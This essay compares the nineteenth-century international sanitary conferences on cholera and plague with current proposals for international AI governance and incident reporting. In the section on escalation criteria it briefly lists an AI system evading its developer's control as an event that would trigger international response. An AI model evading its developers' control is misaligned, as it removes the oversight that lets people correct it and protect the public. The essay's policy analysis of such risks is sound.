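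Much of this depended on using equipment instead of holding ships at anchor. Five days at anchor cost a large steamer far more than a stove and a doctor's wages. The delegates at Venice openly wanted to protect commerce. Count d'Arco, the Italian delegate quoted in *The past and present of pandemic management*, wanted the system with "the least possible interference with the freedom of communication and commerce".

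*Adrien Proust* presents the convention as largely Proust's triumph. He does seem to have found the formula, but the British, in their deal with Vienna, had already accepted the principle of watching ships instead of stopping them. A French draft alone would probably have failed as earlier ones had.

### The pilgrims' convention of 1894

Pilgrims had no delegation and faced harsher rules. Their main quarantine station, al-Tur on the Gulf of Suez, opened in 1877 and could hold 6,000 people. They had to stay for at least fifteen days after the last case of cholera. On landing they stripped, washed and put on a sterilised shirt while staff disinfected their belongings. During epidemics they then moved to guarded sections behind wire fences three metres high.

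The Egyptian government financed the station, and pilgrims also paid fees. The station was meant to stop a disease that spreads through water, but in 1891 the physician Justin Karlinski counted more than two million germs per cubic centimetre in its drinking water. In 1893 the camp held more than 12,000 people and five more ships were approaching when the director asked for help.

The Paris conference of 1894 dealt with the pilgrims' whole journey. Its convention called for medical inspection at the port of departure, better conditions aboard the pilgrim ships, and sanitary controls in the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. Some of these measures were good for the pilgrims, whose ships had been badly overcrowded. Howland calls the approach innovative, because it treated the pilgrimage as a passenger business and regulated the carriers, but also chauvinistic. The Ottoman delegate said nothing during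 the conference, then told his British colleague that he had been boiling inside at its claim to legislate for Turkey.

In 1900 Armand Ruffer, president of the quarantine board in Egypt, was fairly satisfied with the quarantine station at al-Tur. He wrote that the pilgrims there were "so to speak, in our power" and that time mattered little. He would not have written that about passengers on a mail steamer. He was more critical of the diplomats, remarking that gentlemen sitting comfortably in Venice could easily order every pilgrim to be disinfected, although the pilgrims arrived in batches of 500 or 1,000.

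Howland argues that the conventions of 1892 and 1894 succeeded because they were imposed on a weakened Ottoman Empire and on the non-Europeans passing through it. This explains the conventions' terms well but their timing less well, because the empire had also been weak in 1866 and 1874, when European governments made plans for its territory without getting a treaty. Britain was the main holdout at Rome and Venice. The Ottoman government was also more than a victim. It had its own reasons to fear cholera from India and, as Huber points out, became an important force in carrying out the rules.

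### Testing both explanations by date

The science explanation does not fit the Vienna conference of 1874 well. Delegates no longer disputed that cholera was transmissible. Howard-Jones could reply that they still had no laboratory test, but their compromise, which let each government choose between inspection and quarantine, did not require one. Governments still did not turn it into a treaty. The trade explanation accounts for this more easily, because the compromise would not have helped shipowners predict how long a port would hold their ships.

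The Rome conference of 1885 is stronger evidence against the science explanation, though not conclusive. The bacillus was known by then but not generally accepted, and the British investigators who rejected it had only recently reported. The experts may simply have needed a few more years, but the diplomats reached agreement before they did. The agreement at Venice preceded the Hamburg epidemic, whereas Howland dates majority acceptance of Koch's argument to the aftermath of that epidemic and finds doubts at the conferences of 1892, 1893 and 1894.

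Interests alone do not explain that sequence. British shipowners wanted free passage through Suez just as much in 1885 as in 1892, so their wishes cannot explain why a bargain later became possible. The change was partly diplomatic. In 1888 the powers settled the question of free navigation through the canal, which removed one quarrel, and in 1891 Austria-Hungary gave Britain a partner. The change was also partly technical, since a government that trusts steam to kill the germ can let a ship pass after disinfection instead of making it wait.

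The plague convention of 1897 fits neither explanation perfectly. Yersin had described the bacillus three years earlier, but doctors had not accepted that rat fleas carried it, and a port could disinfect every passenger's luggage and still let rats ashore. So governments could agree on rules against a disease without understanding how it spread. Howard-Jones can still point out that they knew which germ caused plague. The trade explanation better accounts for how quickly they agreed. Plague had broken out in Bombay in 1896, other countries were restricting Indian goods and travellers, and Britain now had a strong reason to want agreed limits on those restrictions.

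The most plausible view is that science widened the range of agreements governments could accept, while their interests determined when they reached one. Bacteriology had to provide a control that cost the British less than quarantine and that the French had some reason to trust, but it didn't have to convince Pettenkofer. Interests also determined that the first treaty would cover a canal full of British ships and that pilgrims would bear the heaviest burdens.

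An explanation that combines science and interests can be made to fit almost any date, because one can appeal to whichever is needed. This one would be weakened if the politics of the Suez Canal had not changed between the Rome and Venice conferences, but they did change, with the settlement of 1888 and the deal of 1891. The explanation also allows the forty-one-year delay to be roughly divided in two. Until 1866, delegates disagreed about whether people carried cholera at all, and ignorance explains much of the delay. In the remaining twenty-six years, bargaining was probably the larger obstacle, and the lack of cheap and trusted disinfection made it harder.

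Epidemics also affected the timing. Howland observes that the conferences usually disbanded without a ratified agreement and met again when another epidemic reminded governments of the problem. Cholera in Russia and central Europe, for example, led to the meeting of 1874. But epidemics explain why delegates met much better than whether they agreed, because epidemics preceded the failures as well as the successes. They also pushed governments both toward agreement and away from it, since a frightened public wants its ports closed.

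Outbreaks seem to have had more effect once governments had a workable model. European states had recently shut one another out after the cholera outbreak in Hamburg, and at Dresden in 1893 they extended control by information from the Suez Canal to their own territories. Each government would report weekly by telegraph where cholera had broken out, when it had started, and how many people had fallen ill and died. In 1897 delegates completed a plague convention about six months after the authorities in Bombay recognised the outbreak there. The cholera outbreak at Mecca in 1865 had also brought governments to a conference within a year, but they had no model to copy and produced no treaty.

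## How writers on AI governance use the record

People who want governments to agree on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) hardly mention the sanitary conferences, and no well-known work on AI governance appears to discuss them at length. A few writers draw comparisons with the World Health Organization (WHO) or its International Health Regulations (IHR), but they make a different point. A writer can recommend the IHR as a model without any view on why governments took so long to agree on such rules.

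### The precedents they prefer

Most of the historical examples used by writers on AI governance are nuclear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the other models that scholars have used when proposing international AI institutions, including civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, financial standards and arms control. Health appears only as "international health partnerships", a phrase that fits vaccine-buying funds better than quarantine treaties. The case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) come from nuclear, chemical, biosecurity and export-control agreements. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at the history of several regimes to judge whether AI needs one central organisation, and warned that such a body might be slow and brittle. The partly ratified sanitary conventions would have been a good example of that slowness.

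RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* takes its nineteenth-century example from the telegraph union of 1865, not the sanitary conferences. European governments founded that union a year before the Istanbul conference, with far less trouble. Everyone gained from common telegraph rules, because a line that stops at the border is little use to either side, whereas quarantine rules left some parties worse off, as AI rules probably will.

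*Accountability Infrastructure* (2023) comes closest to using this history. It draws on miasma theory and British sanitary law to argue for limits on how online platforms optimise their services, but it concerns domestic regulation and does not use the conferences in its argument. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows instead from epidemiology, sorting AI harms into phases so that regulators can see whether a new rule is making a particular harm rarer.

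Readers who look up the conferences will probably find a short version of the story first. *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021), a paper on modelling deaths, says the first five conferences failed because there was no clear scientific explanation of cholera. That account leaves out the Suez Canal and the British merchant fleet. A reader who applied it to AI would conclude that governments should settle the science before they negotiate, a conclusion the dates support only partly, at best.

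### The emergency test in the health regulations

Annex 2 of the IHR is a flowchart that tells a government when it must notify the WHO of a health event. Since the 2005 revision, a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza has been enough. For other events, including outbreaks of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
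- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO's director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. Governments must always assess cholera using these questions, but it no longer triggers notification by itself. The last question raises a problem the conferences also faced, because it treats the reaction of other governments as part of the emergency.

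In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) set out to build a similar flowchart for AI. They reviewed the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 law and the emergency rules of several other fields, and arrived at eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response.

Gomez and colleagues borrow from Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) the short list of diseases that governments must always report. They propose that some AI events should likewise trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed any harm. These include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), and a system evading its developer's control. As with smallpox, waiting for a death toll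 would use up the time in which other countries could act. Gomez and colleagues also follow the IHR in ignoring intent. Under the IHR, a government must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

Gomez and colleagues replace Annex 2's two-out-of-four test with a flowchart that asks first whether AI was involved, and later how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. An incident that has done little damage so far can still qualify if it is spreading. But the first question makes the scheme stricter than Annex 2 in one respect. When they tried the criteria on ten real incidents, five called for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for no action. One of those three was an alleged ricin plot in India, which was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A health official with an unexplained cluster of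 deaths would not have to identify the cause before telling the WHO. AI probably needs a filter of this kind, since without one almost any crime involving a computer might count.

Gomez and colleagues' most useful finding is that, for most types of incident, the developer sees the danger first but has the least incentive to report it. They conclude that reporting should be compulsory. The sanitary record, which they do not draw on, suggests that compulsion may not be enough. The Dresden convention had to pair the duty to report with limits on how other governments could respond. A company that reports a stolen model may likewise lose customers and invite an investigation. In the fields they reviewed, the closest parallel to the Dresden bargain is probably civil aviation's no-blame principle, under which investigators look for causes and leave punishment to others. The Future Society's *Serious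 AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also lists the difficulty of encouraging disclosure among its main findings.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses the WHO more loosely. The paper, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, places the WHO beside the agencies for nuclear energy, climate science, trade, aviation and shipping. It treats the WHO as a model for information-sharing, early warning and rapid joint intervention. This is generous to an organisation whose advice on borders most governments ignored during Covid-19. The paper does say that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", partly because negotiations take years while AI systems change monthly or even weekly.

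### Agreeing on the science first

Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), gave an early version of the argument that experts should reach a consensus before governments attempt a treaty. Among other bodies, they proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to establish what experts agree on about the risks and benefits of the most advanced systems. They had in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so any link to cholera is an inference, but their reasoning is close to what Cooper took from the sanitary conferences.

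Governments and scientists have since built much of this. The International AI Safety Report, launched in 2024, draws on scientists from more than thirty countries. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Leading Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists that helped prepare several arms control treaties.

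The sanitary record gives this programme only moderate support. In 1866 the delegates agreed that people carried cholera, but their agreement did not produce a treaty. A panel could likewise persuade every government that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous and leave them just as unwilling to pay for the remedy. By 1892, steam disinfection had helped by offering a cheap control that both sides trusted. An AI equivalent might be a test that reliably separates dangerous models from safe ones without exposing a company's secrets. Governments have not yet agreed on such a test.

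Control over the evidence also matters, as it did when Cuningham disciplined medical officers in India. Private companies now own most of the technical evaluations of advanced AI models, and they can distort the evidence by publishing less, without punishing anyone.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty to regulate AI while the science is still uncertain. It bases part of this argument on a World Trade Organization agreement that allows a country to adopt health measures provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. The Mediterranean ports took a similar approach when they detained ships from India, and they were right on the central question of whether travellers carried cholera. But provisional measures can outlast their purpose, as the French cordon on the Pyrenees did. To guard against this, the trade agreement requires governments to look for better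 evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

### Waiting for a disaster

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that more expertise will help much on its own. They think binding agreement on the most advanced AI is close to impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty and China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. They expect that only a crisis could change this quickly, and they want governments to prepare for one.

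Their main success story is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. All the major economies had failing banks at the same time, regulators understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for dealing with such attacks. The response to Covid-19 is the failure among the cases. The disease officially killed more than seven million people, yet governments quarrelled over its origin, competed for vaccines and mostly followed their own policies.

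Wilkinson and colleagues study three cases chosen for their variety, which cannot show how often a crisis leads to agreement. The sanitary conferences, which they do not use, are more informative here because much the same governments faced the same few diseases repeatedly. Outbreaks led quickly to treaties only once governments had the Venice convention to copy, which fits the paper's advice to draft agreements before they are needed. The paper's example is an amendment on refrigerant gases that negotiators had ready years before governments adopted it at Kigali in 2016.

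The Venice convention, however, was a working agreement about one canal, and delegates at Dresden could see what it required of them. This seems to favor seeking a small AI agreement now over drafting a large one and holding it in reserve. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* reaches a similar view from nuclear history, where governments shared the broad aim of avoiding nuclear war but dealt with testing and proliferation in separate treaties.

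Wilkinson and colleagues also say that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally. The bargain of 1892 does not fit this well. Italy was far more exposed than Britain to cholera coming through the canal, but the two could agree because Italy mainly wanted warning and Britain mainly wanted passage. Unequal harm may matter less when each side has something the other wants.

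The paper is perhaps a little too harsh on the response to Covid-19, which it says produced few or no lasting international arrangements. The amended International Health Regulations are an obvious counterexample, but the WHO still cannot enforce them, so the disagreement is partly about how much rules must achieve to count as a lasting arrangement.

### How far the comparison holds

David Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), objects to all comparisons between AI and biological risks. He argues that pathogens attack human bodies, which change slowly and which doctors understand fairly well, while AI could do harm in too many ways to list in advance. If so, quarantines and vaccines are poor guides to controlling AI.

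One reply is that the sanitary comparison concerns the diplomacy, not the hazard. Delegates in Paris had to persuade suspicious governments to accept definite losses for an uncertain benefit, and negotiators on AI have to do the same. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of institutional case studies, takes a compatible approach, focusing more on which functions AI governance needs than on which institution AI most resembles. This reply is fair, but the hazard also affects the diplomacy, because it determines what an inspector can see and who profits from ignoring it.

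Delegates to the sanitary conferences disagreed about the cause of cholera and its remedy, but none of them doubted that it was deadly, because people were visibly dying of it. Governments now disagree about whether the worst harms from AI will happen at all. Smaller harms are already visible, and the World Internet Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that increase probably reflects greater attention, since the figures come from a monitor that relies on news coverage. AI negotiators have the harder task in this respect, because they are asking governments to pay for protection against the worst harms, which have not yet happened.

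AI is better compared to the steamship than to cholera, because companies and governments badly want it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years. Everybody valued steamships too, although they sometimes carried disease. Disinfecting a ship with steam could kill the germ without damaging the ship. It is much harder to remove the danger from an AI model without removing some of its usefulness, because a model that can find software flaws for the owner can also find them for a thief.

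The number of powers that must consent also differs. A canal deal that satisfied Britain covered most of the problem. On AI, both the United States and China would have to agree, and each fears that the other will cheat. The Mediterranean states also had leverage over Britain because they could detain its ships in their ports. Countries without leading AI companies can restrict access to their markets, but many depend on American or Chinese technology and are reluctant to risk losing it.

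The comparison looks worst for AI on timing. The evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. On its mostly software-related tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, forty-one years is too long to wait, and even the WHO's quick procedure looks slow. The latest IHR amendments took nearly sixteen months to come into force, long enough for the task length to grow about twentyfold if the trend held.

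Cholera behaved much the same in 1892 as in 1851, so a late treaty could still fit the disease. An AI treaty that names particular capabilities may be out of date before governments ratify it. Rules about procedure should last longer. The duty to notify other governments, for example, has survived since Dresden despite changes in ships, medicine and the list of diseases.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026, is a small present-day test of international agreement on shared risks. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts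 about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

A canal convention without Britain would not have covered most of the ships. The Paris Call is in a slightly better position, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though their government did not. Shipping companies never signed the sanitary conventions, and it is unclear how much a company's promise is worth if its government later objects or its competitors ignore the rule.

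The promise of shared alerts resembles the Dresden duty to notify. In return for notification, Dresden limited how governments could react to bad news, but the Call seems to have no similar limit. A company that discovers a serious incident will have to weigh its promise against the harm it might suffer from reporting, much as a port with its first cases of cholera weighed that harm in 1850.
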